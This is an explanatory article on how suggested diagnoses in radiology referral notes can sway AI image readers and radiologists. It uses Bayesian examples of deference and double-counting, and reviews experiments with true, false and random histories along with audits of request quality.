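# Suggestive referral notes and deference risk in AI reading of medical images

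## Referral notes, AI image readers and when following the note is an error

A referral note is the text a clinician sends when requesting a medical image. It usually describes the patient's symptoms and history, includes a question, and often names the disease the clinician suspects. A radiologist, a doctor who specializes in interpreting images, uses both the note and the image to write a report for the clinician. In public collections of X-rays and reports, the note appears under the heading "indication".

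Several kinds of AI system now interpret medical images, and some also receive the referral note. If a clinician writes that she suspects pneumonia and the system outputs pneumonia, she may think the X-ray has confirmed her suspicion, when the system may have got the word from her note. Radiologists have always had a version of this problem, since a patient's history sometimes helps them and sometimes misleads them. Lee, Kim and Choi found in *MC-CXR* (2026), a set of chest X-ray tests, that vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, often drop a correct answer when the accompanying text suggests a different one.

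An AI system should take the referral note into account, because the note may contain information that an X-ray cannot show. Some movement toward the referrer's suspected diagnosis is therefore correct. Deference is the error of moving an image reading further toward that diagnosis than the information in the note justifies. To distinguish deference from appropriate movement, one has to know what information the note contained and how strongly it supported the diagnosis.

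### One request, from referrer to report

*Eyes on the Image* (2025), a paper on training chest X-ray models with records of where radiologists looked, reproduces a fairly ordinary request. The patient is a woman with cirrhosis and alcoholic hepatitis who recently had pneumonia and, a week earlier, a fever of 101.1°F. The referrer then asks, "evidence of PNA?", using hospital shorthand for pneumonia.

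The cirrhosis, the hepatitis, the earlier pneumonia and the fever are factual claims that somebody could check against the patient's record, whatever the X-ray looks like. The question sets what the radiologist's report has to address. The suggested diagnosis, pneumonia, is the referrer's opinion about what the facts add up to. Here the same three words contain both the question and the suggested diagnosis, which makes it hard to give an AI system one without the other. The two can sometimes be separated. *MedTVT-R1* (2025) reproduces a request for a woman with new fluid in her abdomen, in which the referrer wrote only "eval for infection", a question that barely suggests a diagnosis.

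The radiologist found the first woman's lungs clear, with no consolidation (the filling of air spaces typical of pneumonia) and no fluid around them. The impression, which is the summary at the end of the report, has two items. The radiologist answered the question by reporting no focal consolidation, and also noted a feeding tube in place, which nobody had asked about.

Hospitals ask referrers to name the disease they suspect. Since 2018, the order form in Stanford's emergency department has included a pre-filled prompt, "what, when, where, concern for", and an example that ends in a concern for appendicitis. Larson et al. (2025), in *Assessing Completeness of Clinical Histories Accompanying Imaging Orders*, used language models to check that department's notes for five elements: relevant past history, symptoms, when they began, where they are, and the "clinical concern". Only 26.2% of 48,942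 notes had all five. Requests at other hospitals are also incomplete. El Hajjami, Bouktib and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Radiology Requests Are the Norm*, audited 400 requests in Marrakech and found that 268 gave the clinical purpose of the examination. An AI system that takes notes as input will therefore receive many partial ones, presumably including some that name a suspected disease with hardly any facts to support it.

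Larson et al. define "clinical concern" as a single category covering the referrer's worry, the diagnoses under consideration and the main question. Two radiologists and the models agreed very well on what belonged in it (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.85 to 0.93). So software can probably separate the concern from the facts, but separating the suggested diagnosis from the question would require finer labels.

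A language model, rather than the referrer, may have written the note. In UCSF Sohn Lab's *Large Language Models Improve Clinical History Summarization for Radiology*, 20 radiologists rated notes that language models had composed from the patient's record as more comprehensive and more factual than the referrers' originals. Such notes could well contain better facts, but a "suspicion" in one may be the model's summary of what an earlier clinician wrote.

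Many chest X-ray models train on *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), a release of 377,110 images from a Boston hospital with the matching reports. Radiologists there could see a short text giving the patient's condition and the reason for the examination. The hospital's report files included clinical information imported from the patient's record, but Johnson and colleagues removed it before release and kept the part the radiologist wrote. An indication line in the public files therefore comes from the radiologist's document and may not match what the referrer typed.

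### Where the note enters an AI system

An image-only classifier takes the pixels of an image and outputs a probability for each finding on a fixed list, so it cannot defer to a referral note because it never receives one. Detection software, which marks suspicious areas on the image, often takes only the image too. One recent detection product is DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). However, a product's category does not show what text it takes, so a buyer has to ask.

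An image-only classifier can still pick up some text without the referral note. X-ray machines often write words into the image, and Johnson and colleagues found examples such as "MICU", for medical intensive care unit. A classifier could learn that such patients are sicker, but this is much less specific than a suggested diagnosis. Notes can also influence the classifier during training, because its training labels commonly come from reports by radiologists who had read the notes. However, the classifier cannot change its answer in response to the current patient's note.

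Other classifiers combine the image with the text. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, compared several on 15,000 chest examinations, each with two images. Of the text, only the indication is a fair input, because it exists before anyone interprets the image, while the findings and impression come afterwards. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC was 0.643 with one image, 0.694 with two images, 0.749 with the indication alone, and 0.780 with two images plus the indication.

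The notes predicted the findings better than the images did, which is a little alarming, but the comparison favored the notes. Shahid and Iqbal used an image network pretrained on everyday photographs and did not tune it to X-rays. They also took the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and radiologists normally have the indication when they write. Still, the notes seldom stated the answer outright. A word search of the indications for 1,349 test examinations found one mention of edema and six of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), two of the five target findings. Most of the notes' predictive power must have come from less direct content, which would include facts about the patient and perhaps suspicions of related diseases.

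Vision-language models mix the note and the image even more closely. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained several to write chest X-ray reports. Their prompt starts with an instruction to write the findings or the impression, followed by text under headings for the history and indication, the imaging technique and earlier studies for comparison, and then the images. The model receives all this as a single sequence and writes the report one word fragment at a time, having been trained to match what radiologists wrote. Nothing in this format marks the referrer's opinion as a different kind of input from the image. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, warn that when a model reasons at length in words, its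 later steps may rely more on the preceding text than on the image. Their report generator returns to the X-ray, region by region, before it writes the report.

Kang and colleagues measured what the indication contributed by adding inputs one at a time to MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how well the findings in the generated report match those in the radiologist's. On the main test set, adding the indication barely changed the score for the findings section, from 41.9 to 42.0, but raised the score for the impression from 53.4 to 55.0. This is roughly the pattern one would hope for, since the note should bear more on what the image means than on what is visible in it. But a model scores higher in this test by using the note as the radiologist did, even if the radiologist used it badly, so the rise cannot show that the model used the note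 well.

Not every report generator uses the referral note. *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* (2025) defines the task as producing a report from an image and a general text prompt, without the indication. A model can also receive the note after the image has been read. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a text model that never receives the image. It drafts the impression from the radiologist's findings and the indication, under instructions to answer the referrer's question first and to rely exclusively on the report text. These instructions can conflict when the findings don't settle the question. If the referrer asks about pneumonia, for example, the model still has to write an impression even though the report text doesn't contain the answer.

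Commercial products are moving toward handling more text. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company statement from November, describes software that drafts a report from the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's clinical history. The designation speeds up regulatory review, but the FDA has not cleared the software. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that another company, Aidoc, got the same designation in June for a feature that drafts chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings. Anyone evaluating such a product should find out which text reaches the model, at what step, and whether the hospital can switch it off, because otherwise there is no way to get an image-only reading for comparison.

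### How far a reader should move toward the note

Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, calls a radiology report an opinion that the radiologist reaches by weighing evidence, and says the patient's clinical circumstances heavily influence it. Lee and colleagues build the same idea into their tests of AI models. A model that always trusts the accompanying text fails, while one that always ignores it may look stable but has not shown that it can use good information.

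Bayes' rule gives the right amount of movement. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 80% becomes odds of 4 and 50% becomes odds of 1. The rule is:

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express belief before the new evidence and the posterior odds express belief after it. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence: how probable it is if the patient has the disease, divided by how probable it is if the patient does not. A ratio above 1 favors the disease, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless. With a note and an image there are two pieces of evidence, so there are two ratios to multiply:

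> odds given note and image = odds before either × ratio for the note × ratio for the image, given the note

Facts in the note can legitimately affect both the note's ratio and the image's ratio. Fever makes pneumonia more likely before anyone has looked at the X-ray, so it affects the note's ratio. The recent pneumonia in the cirrhosis patient's history also affects the image's ratio. Shadows from pneumonia can linger on X-rays for weeks after the patient recovers, so a shadow in her lung would be weaker evidence of a new infection than the same shadow in somebody who had been well. A reader without the note would miss this. *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* states that indications tend to contain clinical information that may not be visible on the X-ray.

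An opinion is harder to weigh because its likelihood ratio depends on the referrer's habits. Suppose one doctor writes "pneumonia?" for 60% of the patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. Her suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 3, perhaps because she listened to the patient's chest and did not write down what she heard. If a colleague writes it for 90% of the patients who have it and 80% of those who don't, the ratio is about 1.1, and a reader should give his suspicion almost no weight. Both notes contain the same words, so an AI system that receives only the words cannot distinguish between the two doctors.

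The referrer's opinion is worth even less when the note already contains the facts behind it. Suppose 10% of the patients a clinic sends for chest X-rays have pneumonia (odds of 1 to 9), and a fever multiplies the odds by 3. A referrer records a patient's fever and, purely because of it, adds "pneumonia?" The X-ray is uninformative, so the correct odds are 1 to 3, or 25%. A system that counts the fever and then multiplies by 3 again for the suspicion gets even odds, or 50%. The increase from 10% to 25% is correct use of the note, and the further increase to 50% is deference.

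These numbers are invented, and in real cases nobody knows the justified answer to the nearest percent. The definition is still useful because, under it, a change of answer after seeing the note is neither always a failure nor always excused by context. Counting every change as a failure would penalize a system for taking a patient's fever into account.

How much the note should influence the reading depends on the image. If a referrer puts the probability of pneumonia at 80% and the X-ray is strong evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 0.05, the odds fall from 4 to 0.2 and the probability to 17%. The note's influence should also depend on whether the report is naming a disease or describing an appearance. Early pneumonia may not show on an X-ray, so a fever can justify keeping pneumonia as a possible diagnosis when the lungs look clear, but it does not justify reporting a consolidation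 on a plainly clear image. Faint shadows are harder to judge, because a fever makes it somewhat more likely that a doubtful shadow is real.

### Counting the same opinion twice

The note can mislead in a second way, even when the AI makes no mistake. Suppose a referrer is 80% sure of pneumonia, which is odds of 4, and says so in the note. The image is mild evidence against pneumonia, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5. The correct posterior odds are 4 × 0.5 = 2, or a probability of 67%. The AI starts from the referrer's belief, weighs the image correctly, and reports that the patient probably has pneumonia, with odds of 2.

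The referrer takes the AI's result to be what the X-ray showed, so she treats the 2 as new evidence from the image and multiplies her starting odds of 4 (80%) by it. That gives odds of 8, or 89%. The X-ray should have lowered her confidence, but it rose because the AI's answer already included the opinion from her note and she counted it twice.

If the referrer's prior odds are *O* and the image's ratio is *L*, the correct final odds are *O* × *L*, but she ends up at *O*² × *L*. Her final odds are wrong by a factor of *O*, so above 50%, a stronger initial suspicion produces a larger error. Below 50%, *O* is less than 1 and her final odds are too low, as the second row shows.

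| Referrer's belief before the image | Image likelihood ratio | Correct belief, and the AI's output | Belief if the referrer counts the AI's output as image evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (odds 4) | 0.5 | 67% (odds 2) | 89% (odds 8) |
| 20% (odds 0.25) | 2 | 33% (odds 0.5) | 11% (odds 0.125) |

In that second case, the image favors the disease, but the referrer concludes that it is nearly excluded. In practice, this happens without anyone multiplying odds. A clinician reads "probable pneumonia" and feels their suspicion is confirmed, or reads "pneumonia unlikely" and stops looking.

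By the definition above, the AI in this example did not defer. Its 67% is the correct probability that the patient has pneumonia, but it doesn't reflect what the X-ray added, which was slight evidence against pneumonia. A report can therefore give an accurate diagnosis and still mislead readers about the evidence in the image, and a test that scores only the final diagnosis will not catch this.

Radiologists' reports have the same ambiguity. *RadPhi-3* (2024) reproduces a request that gives the history as cirrhosis with confusion, "question pneumonia". The radiologist found fluid around both lungs, with shadows next to it that could be "atelectasis versus pneumonia" (atelectasis is partial collapse of the lung). That advice may be sound, but the referrer cannot tell from the report whether the radiologist listed pneumonia because of how the shadows look or because the referrer had suggested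 it. An AI draft can introduce the same problem at another step, because a radiologist who has already read the note may take a draft that includes the referrer's suspicion as an independent second opinion.

Some radiologists word their reports so that the clinical information is counted only once. One of the reference reports in Kang and colleagues' dataset describes a shadow that may be atelectasis or lung inflammation "in the appropriate clinical context". With this wording, the radiologist reports what the image allows and leaves the clinical part to the person who has examined the patient.

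An image-only classifier avoids counting the referrer's opinion twice, but its output also depends on how common the disease was in its training data. Suppose 10% of the training patients had pneumonia. For our mildly negative image, a well-calibrated classifier (one whose probabilities match how often the disease is present) will output odds of 1/9 × 0.5 = 1/18, or about 5%. A referrer who concludes that the X-ray has nearly ruled out pneumonia is also wrong, because her own correct figure is still 67%. To recover the image's ratio of 0.5, someone has to divide the classifier's odds by the odds in the training population. To keep the referrer from counting her suspicion again, a system that takes the note could give two labelled results: the image counts slightly against pneumonia, and the probability with her suspicion included is 67%.

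## Deciding whether the reader should see the history: evidence from radiologists

A hospital could rule out deference to the referral note by hiding it from whoever reads the image. Radiologists have been testing the effect of this since at least 1963, by reading the same images with and without the patient's history. In these experiments, "history" can mean anything from a site of pain to a named diagnosis. Radiologists usually do somewhat worse without the history. However, most of the experiments supplied true histories, and the few that supplied false ones suggest that radiologists follow those too.

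### What the reviews found

Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, collected 16 studies in which the same people read the same tests both with and without clinical information. Overall, accuracy improved with the information, and it did not fall significantly in any study. The improvement was smaller in the ten studies that used patients' actual information, which is what a hospital would supply, than in the six that used plausible invented information.

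In *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (2020), Castillo, Steffens and colleagues reviewed 20 studies, 16 of them on accuracy, and also concluded that clinical information helps. They gave the studies a median quality score of four out of nine. A third review, by Yapp, Brennan and Ekpo, covered 22 studies. According to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, performance improved in 15, did not change significantly in six and fell in one.

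This is weaker support than three separate reviews would suggest. Castillo and colleagues set out to update Loy and Irwig's review, so many of the same experiments are presumably counted more than once. Counting studies also gives an experiment with seven cases the same weight as one with hundreds. Small (2021), in *The role of clinical history in the interpretation of chest radiographs*, looked only at chest X-rays and called the evidence conflicting.

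Castillo and colleagues' text is also more favorable than their tables. They count a 1993 experiment by Babcook among those showing significant improvement, but their table shows more false positives and slightly worse overall performance. They write that 38% of reports changed in Leslie's study of CT scans, but the figure was 19 out of 100. They also present 43% as the share of reports that changed in a study by Lacson, but it was the share that missing or wrong information might have affected. These errors don't overturn the review, but anyone relying on it to justify feeding notes to an AI system should check the original studies.

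### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the reader calls negative. Suppose a radiologist has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% without the history, and 75% and 80.5% with it. With the history she finds more disease but also raises more false alarms, so it isn't obvious whether the history has helped her tell sick patients from healthy ones.

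Signal detection theory offers a way to find out. It assumes that each image gives the reader an impression of how abnormal it looks. Across healthy patients these impressions form a bell curve, and across diseased patients they form another, centered higher. In the simplest version, called equal-variance, the two curves have the same width. The reader calls disease whenever the impression exceeds her threshold. Her discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations:

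> d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area below it. The radiologist's d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 without the history and 0.67 + 0.86 = 1.53 with it. She tells patients apart as well as before but is readier to call disease. Plotting her sensitivity against her false-alarm rate at every possible threshold gives her receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. Changing her threshold moves her along the same curve, while better discrimination puts her on a higher one.

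A lower threshold for calling disease can look like better accuracy. If half the patients in the experiment have the disease, lowering the threshold raises the radiologist's share of correct answers from 75% to 78%, but if one in ten has it, her share falls from 87% to 80%. Experimenters often include far more disease than a clinic would see, so when a study counts only correct answers, readers can score higher just by calling disease more readily. Schreiber's 1963 experiment has this weakness. Its 11 readers got significantly more of 100 chest X-rays right when they had the history.

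ROC analysis solves that problem but leaves a second one, which matters more for deference. Suppose the radiologist lowers her threshold when a note suggests disease and raises it by the same amount when a note suggests health. The following figures come from the same invented reader:

| Notes supplied | Sensitivity | Specificity | Apparent d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% | 1.53 |
| All suggest disease | 75% | 80.5% | 1.53 |
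| All correct | 75% | 95.6% | 2.38 |
| All wrong | 43% | 80.5% | 0.69 |

The radiologist gets the same information from the images in every row. When all the notes are correct, her discrimination seems to improve greatly, and a colleague who copied the notes without looking at any images would get a perfect score. Under Bayes' rule, she is right to move toward an informative note. But an experiment with only correct notes measures both the notes and the reader, and it can't detect deference because a reader who defers scores very well.

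### Experiments with true histories

McNeil (1983) had four readers interpret 89 head CT scans, first knowing only the patient's age and sex and then, several weeks later, with the full neurological history. The average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.944 to 0.977, which a change of threshold alone would not produce. Song, Song and colleagues, in *Impact of clinical history on film interpretation*, found a larger rise, from 0.75 to 0.84, among eight readers of 109 patients' X-rays. In both experiments the reading with the history always came second, so practice may explain some of the gain. Neither result shows whether the readers saw more in the images or just added the history to what they had already seen.

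The best evidence that a history can help a radiologist see more comes from histories that say where to look. In a 2014 experiment by Sarwar, which Castillo and colleagues describe, seven radiologists read 226 foot X-rays with a written history and again with a drawing that marked where the foot hurt. The drawing raised sensitivity to subtle fractures from 67% to 73%, and specificity went from 93% to 94%, so the radiologists had not simply become readier to call a fracture. Patients without fractures presumably had sore feet too. If so, the mark showed where to look but revealed little about whether anything was broken, and calling a fracture wherever there was a mark would not have helped.

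Other fracture studies had similar results. In a 1988 experiment by Berbaum, telling radiologists the site of the injury raised true positives without changing false positives. Rickett's 1992 study of limb injuries replaced simple descriptions such as "injured hand" with the exact location of the symptoms. Correct readings rose from 72.3% to 80.3%, though a lower threshold for calling an image abnormal could explain part of the increase.

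There is less evidence about giving the reader a suspected diagnosis. In two experiments in the 1980s, Berbaum's group gave six radiologists a tentative diagnosis for each chest X-ray. The diagnosis helped them find varied and complex abnormalities but not simple nodules. Castillo and colleagues excluded the first experiment because of its low quality. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) point out in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* that the history agreed with the final diagnosis in that first experiment and in the other main experiments before their own. The human evidence therefore supports giving an AI system the site of a patient's pain more strongly than it supports giving it the referrer's suspected diagnosis.

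A history probably matters most when the image is hard to read. Mullins's 2002 study, which Castillo and colleagues also include, compared stroke patients' scan reports with their diagnoses at discharge. On CT, where an early stroke can be hard to see, radiologists detected 52% of strokes when the request mentioned stroke and 38% when it did not. On MRI, they detected about 95% either way. However, nobody assigned the requests at random, and referrers may mention stroke more often when the signs are obvious. Those strokes may also be easier to see on CT.

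### Experiments with suggestive or false histories

In 1981, Doubilet and Herman gave radiologists seven chest X-ray cases containing eight subtle abnormalities. Castillo and colleagues report that the radiologists found 38% of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated and 84% when it suggested the abnormality. The history had suggested all nine false positives.

A lower threshold alone could produce a rise that large. A reader who started with a false-alarm rate of 1% would end up at about 15%. We can't work out the rate from the count of nine without knowing how many chances there were for a false alarm. Norman and colleagues call the increase in false positives small, which suggests that the threshold was not the whole explanation. The pattern of the errors is still worrying, because when these radiologists reported something that wasn't there, it was what the note had led them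 to expect.

An experimenter has to attach both true and false notes to the same images to separate the note's effect from the image's. Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) did this for bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways in young children, in *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*. Norman and largely the same colleagues had described an experiment with the same design a year earlier. The two papers may well report the same readings, so I would not count them as independent confirmation.

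Norman and colleagues recruited four expert pediatric radiologists. For 26 ambiguous X-rays, from both sick and healthy children, two radiologists saw the history "fever, cough, and tachypnea" (rapid breathing) and the other two saw "preoperative screen in a well child". Another 24 X-rays were clear-cut and always came with a true history, so that the radiologists would not suspect that some histories were false.

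The experts marked which of five features of bronchiolitis, such as over-inflated lungs, they could see. On the ambiguous X-rays from healthy children, they reported each feature 28% of the time on average with the fever history and 14% with the well-child history. On those from sick children, the history made almost no difference (32% and 34%). With the fever history, the experts therefore reported nearly as many signs of disease in healthy children as in sick ones. They also rated how likely bronchiolitis was, from −3 to +3, and with the fever history the average ratings for the two groups were nearly the same (−0.80 and −0.83).

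This looks like worse discrimination, not just a lower threshold, but the evidence is borderline. The difference between healthy and sick children was significant when Norman and colleagues analyzed the features individually, but not when they counted features per X-ray. They declined to conclude whether discrimination or the threshold had changed. They also had no proper baseline of readings without a history. A rough comparison with earlier readings suggested that the well-child history had made the experts report fewer features, rather than the fever history making them report more. First-year trainees were about as susceptible to the histories as the experts.

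The history changed what the experts said they saw, as well as the disease they inferred. This matters for AI reports because a clinician who reads that the lungs are over-inflated will probably take it as an observation. Norman and colleagues do not call the history's influence improper in ordinary practice, where the history is normally valid. It causes problems when the history is wrong, or when the clinician counts the same fever twice, first from the history and again through the report it influenced.

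Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000), in *The influence of clinical information on the reporting of CT by radiologists*, used real requests, including their mistakes. Two of three radiologists read each of 50 patients' CT scans before and after learning the clinical information, and they changed 19 of the 100 reports. Of the 15 changed reports with follow-up, ten had become more accurate and five less accurate. The clinical information was incorrect in three of those five. Castillo and colleagues instead write that reports got worse in three of five cases with incorrect information. That would be a rate of harm, which Leslie and colleagues did not measure. The ten-to-five split is weak evidence of a net benefit, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

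Zhianpour and Janghorbani (2003), in *Effect of clinical information on brain CT scan interpretation*, tested the effect of false information on a larger scale. Three radiologists read 100 brain scans with no clinical information, then with true information, and finally with false information that one of the researchers invented. Their reports improved with the true information and got worse with the false information. I put little weight on the exact figures.

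For every radiologist, the number of readings that were correct without information equals the number that stayed the same in all three rounds, which looks like a mix-up. The false information also always came last.

Radiologists can change their answers without any new information. In a separate experiment, Norman and colleagues had three experts read 50 X-rays twice, a week apart, with no history either time. In half of the repeat readings, the expert changed their answer on at least three of the five features. A before-and-after study therefore needs a repeat reading under unchanged conditions, or the experimenter may attribute ordinary inconsistency to the note.

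A history can also mislead by making disease seem more common. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues gave experienced radiologists histories that raised their expectation of finding nodules on chest X-rays, and varied the order of the conditions between readers. With the raised expectation, the radiologists reported more nodules that were not there. Castillo and colleagues object that the histories were too extreme to reflect clinical practice. That objection is fair, but an AI system serving a specialist clinic could receive a long run of notes that all name the same disease.

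### Studies that found no effect

In 1990, Cooperstein had five radiologists read 247 chest X-rays with and without the history. Their performance did not differ significantly for any abnormality studied, including nodules and collapsed lungs, and the history added an average of 6.5 seconds per case. This was one of the larger experiments, so it is decent evidence that a general history adds little to some chest X-ray tasks, but it does not show that a false history would be harmless.

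Castillo and colleagues also count von Kummer's 1996 study of stroke as finding no change in accuracy. Six readers looked at 45 CT scans before and after learning which side of the patient's body was weak. But they knew from the start that all the patients came from a stroke population, and they repeated the readings after only 30 minutes, when they could easily have remembered the scans. The main result was that agreement between the readers did not change, which doesn't show whether their accuracy changed.

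An average change of zero can also hide real effects. In *Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph interpretation* (2013), six radiologists read 100 children's chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, then read them again six months later with the clinical history. Agreement between them barely changed for most findings. Yet each radiologist changed their answer on an average of 10 X-rays when asked whether there was an alveolar infiltrate, the shadow most suggestive of bacterial pneumonia. With the history, three radiologists became more likely to report an infiltrate and two became less likely. A test that reports only the average change could miss deference in the same way, so it should also count the answers that changed in each direction.

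Studies of routine work are also hard to interpret because harder cases may come with more detailed histories. AuntMinnie's *Inadequate history may not affect emergency radiology reads* describes a review of more than 800 cases that referring groups had sent for quality checks. Poor histories were not associated with more errors or more serious ones, and cases with errors had detailed histories more often. The researchers attribute this to clinicians writing more about complicated patients, whose images are also harder to read. A hospital that compares its AI system's errors on long and short notes will have the same problem.

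### How often real requests are incomplete or wrong

The value of showing the note depends on how accurate notes are. The invented radiologist in the table above gains from following notes only if more than about 56% of them are correct, assuming equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and notes that are equally reliable for both. Loy and Irwig asked future researchers to estimate the accuracy of the clinical information they supplied. Most audits of real requests instead measure completeness, which is easier to check.

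Lacson's 2018 study compared requests with the referring clinicians' own notes. Radiology Business' *Patient information incomplete in EHR-based imaging orders compared to clinician notes* reports that 81% of the requests were incomplete and 42% disagreed with the notes. The researchers judged that these problems could have affected the radiologist's interpretation in 135 of 315 examinations (43%), but they did not show that those reports were wrong. The clinicians' notes may contain mistakes too, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a request is right.

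Referrers often leave out the facts that the experiments suggest are most useful. Davies, George and colleagues (2018), in *It's all in the history*, checked 1,548 requests for hospital inpatients and emergency patients. Requests gave the location of a symptom in 74% of cases where it mattered, but mentioned relevant past history in only 49% of cases where it was available. In the Marrakech audit, El Hajjami and colleagues found that 35% of requests referred to earlier imaging.

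Some of the information a referrer writes is lost when staff copy the order into the radiology department's system. *Project to Improve the Transcription of Clinical Order Information* compared original imaging orders with the copies and found that the two were identical in 60% of cases, and in 81% after an effort to improve transcription. An AI connected to the department's system would receive the copy, so an audit of the original orders could overstate the quality of its input.

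In *Can radiology requisition quality reflect clinical reasoning?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on suggested diagnoses. They examined 1,291 emergency CT requests from a hospital in Shanghai and graded only 22.2% as adequate. They also compared the specific diagnoses that referrers named with the final CT reports. Requests named 0.41 diagnoses on average, of which 0.08 matched, so the reports confirmed about one named diagnosis in five. Even among the adequate requests, the figure was only about one in four.

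The one-in-five figure doesn't mean that the referrers were wrong four times out of five. Doctors often request an emergency scan to rule something out, and a suspicion that proves right 20% of the time is informative if the disease is otherwise present in 2% of patients. The figure also can't be compared with the 56% above, which assumed a simple choice between sick and healthy. The scoring method has not been validated, and the radiologists who wrote the reports could see the requests, which may have increased the number of matches.

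Still, if other hospitals are similar, scans will not confirm most of the suggested diagnoses an AI system receives. The experiments with true histories provide little evidence of how a reader performs under those conditions. Before deciding what to pass to the system, a hospital could take a few hundred past requests and check how often the suggested diagnosis was right, using a reference standard set by people who had not seen the requests.

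## Checking for anchoring and missed findings outside the question

A suggestive note can harm a patient in two ways. The report may give a wrong answer to the referrer's question, or leave out a problem the referrer did not ask about. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which both errors occurred. A man with stomach cancer came to an emergency department with abdominal pain, and his CT scan showed fluid and a thickened abdominal lining. The radiologist knew about the cancer and concluded that it had spread. In fact, a feeding tube had slipped out of place, and the liquid food had inflamed the lining. The tube was visible on the scan, but the radiologist overlooked it.

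These errors need separate checks. If the cancer had spread to the lining, the radiologist would have answered the question correctly and might still have missed the tube. So even a supporting note, which points to a real finding, could lead to an omission, and a developer who scores only the answer to the question will not notice it.

### Anchoring, framing and confirmation bias

Anchoring means staying too close to an early estimate or suggestion when later evidence conflicts with it. Framing means drawing different conclusions from the same information because of its wording. A reader might search harder after seeing "a 10% chance of pneumonia" than after seeing "a 90% chance that this is not pneumonia", although the two are equivalent. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) defines confirmation bias as unconsciously seeking evidence for what one already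 believes.

Framing effects are hard to identify in real referral notes because different wording usually reflects different information. A doctor who writes "rule out pneumonia" may well suspect pneumonia less than one who writes "likely pneumonia", so a reader who treats the two notes differently isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Anchoring and confirmation bias often occur together. In another of Onder and colleagues' cases, a ten-year-old girl had a collapsed lung after a car accident, and the radiologist concluded from her CT scan that a main airway had torn. A clinician phoned to say that the girl's breathing tube had been difficult to insert, and asked whether a blocked airway could explain the collapse. The radiologist immediately rejected the idea, then read that such tears usually come with other severe chest injuries, which the girl did not have. The radiologist then looked for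 exceptional cases that fitted the diagnosis instead of reconsidering it. The next day the girl's lung was filling almost normally, which made a torn airway unlikely.

The radiologist anchored on a first impression of the scan, but the clinician's suggestion was correct. Hiding the referral note therefore does not eliminate anchoring. A reader who commits to an interpretation before seeing the note could stick to it too firmly afterwards.

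### Radiologists who received random estimates

Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, tested anchoring with suggestions that contained no information. They recruited radiologists at a radiology society's annual meetings and showed each one a percentage, presented as another radiologist's estimate of the chance that the next mammogram showed cancer. A computer had actually picked the number at random. The radiologist entered an initial estimate, looked at the mammogram for up to a minute (on some trials, only a fifth of a second), and entered a final estimate. Half of the mammograms showed cancer.

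In the first experiment, 12 radiologists read 12 mammograms each. Their initial estimates followed the random numbers closely (correlation 0.68). Their final estimates separated the mammograms with cancer from the others no better than guessing (AUROC 0.46). In the second experiment, 15 other radiologists saw a number before half of their mammograms and a blank before the rest. Their AUROC was 0.48 with the number and 0.71 without it. Viewing time made no significant difference in either experiment, so haste is not an obvious explanation.

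Some of that fall was reasonable, because the radiologists thought the number came from a colleague. Suppose a radiologist uses the number as her prior odds and correctly multiplies it by the likelihood ratio from an image reading as good as the one behind the 0.71. If her impressions of the images follow the equal-variance bell curves described earlier, her AUROC will still drop to about 0.59, because the random numbers mask much of what she learned from the mammograms. Only the further drop, from about 0.59 to 0.48, would count as deference.

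The size of that further drop is very uncertain. Each radiologist gave only 12 readings, so Branch and colleagues had to pool everyone's answers, and many of the radiologists were trainees or specialists in other areas. Branch and colleagues describe the performance without the number as highly accurate, but 0.71 is modest. In their regression analysis, even without the number, the radiologists' final estimates were only about nine percentage points higher for mammograms with cancer than for those without, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). With the number, the difference was half a point. The standard errors suggest that the gap between those two results could also be due to chance (p is roughly 0.24 if they are treated as independent).

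The paper's stronger evidence for anchoring is its regression, in which an initial estimate ten points higher went with a final estimate about five points higher. The paper also argues for anchoring on the grounds that radiologists with high initial estimates tended to revise them downward and those with low ones tended to revise them upward. This argument doesn't work, because an estimate that starts at 95% has little room to rise, and a radiologist who forgot her initial estimate and judged only the image would show the same pattern even more strongly.

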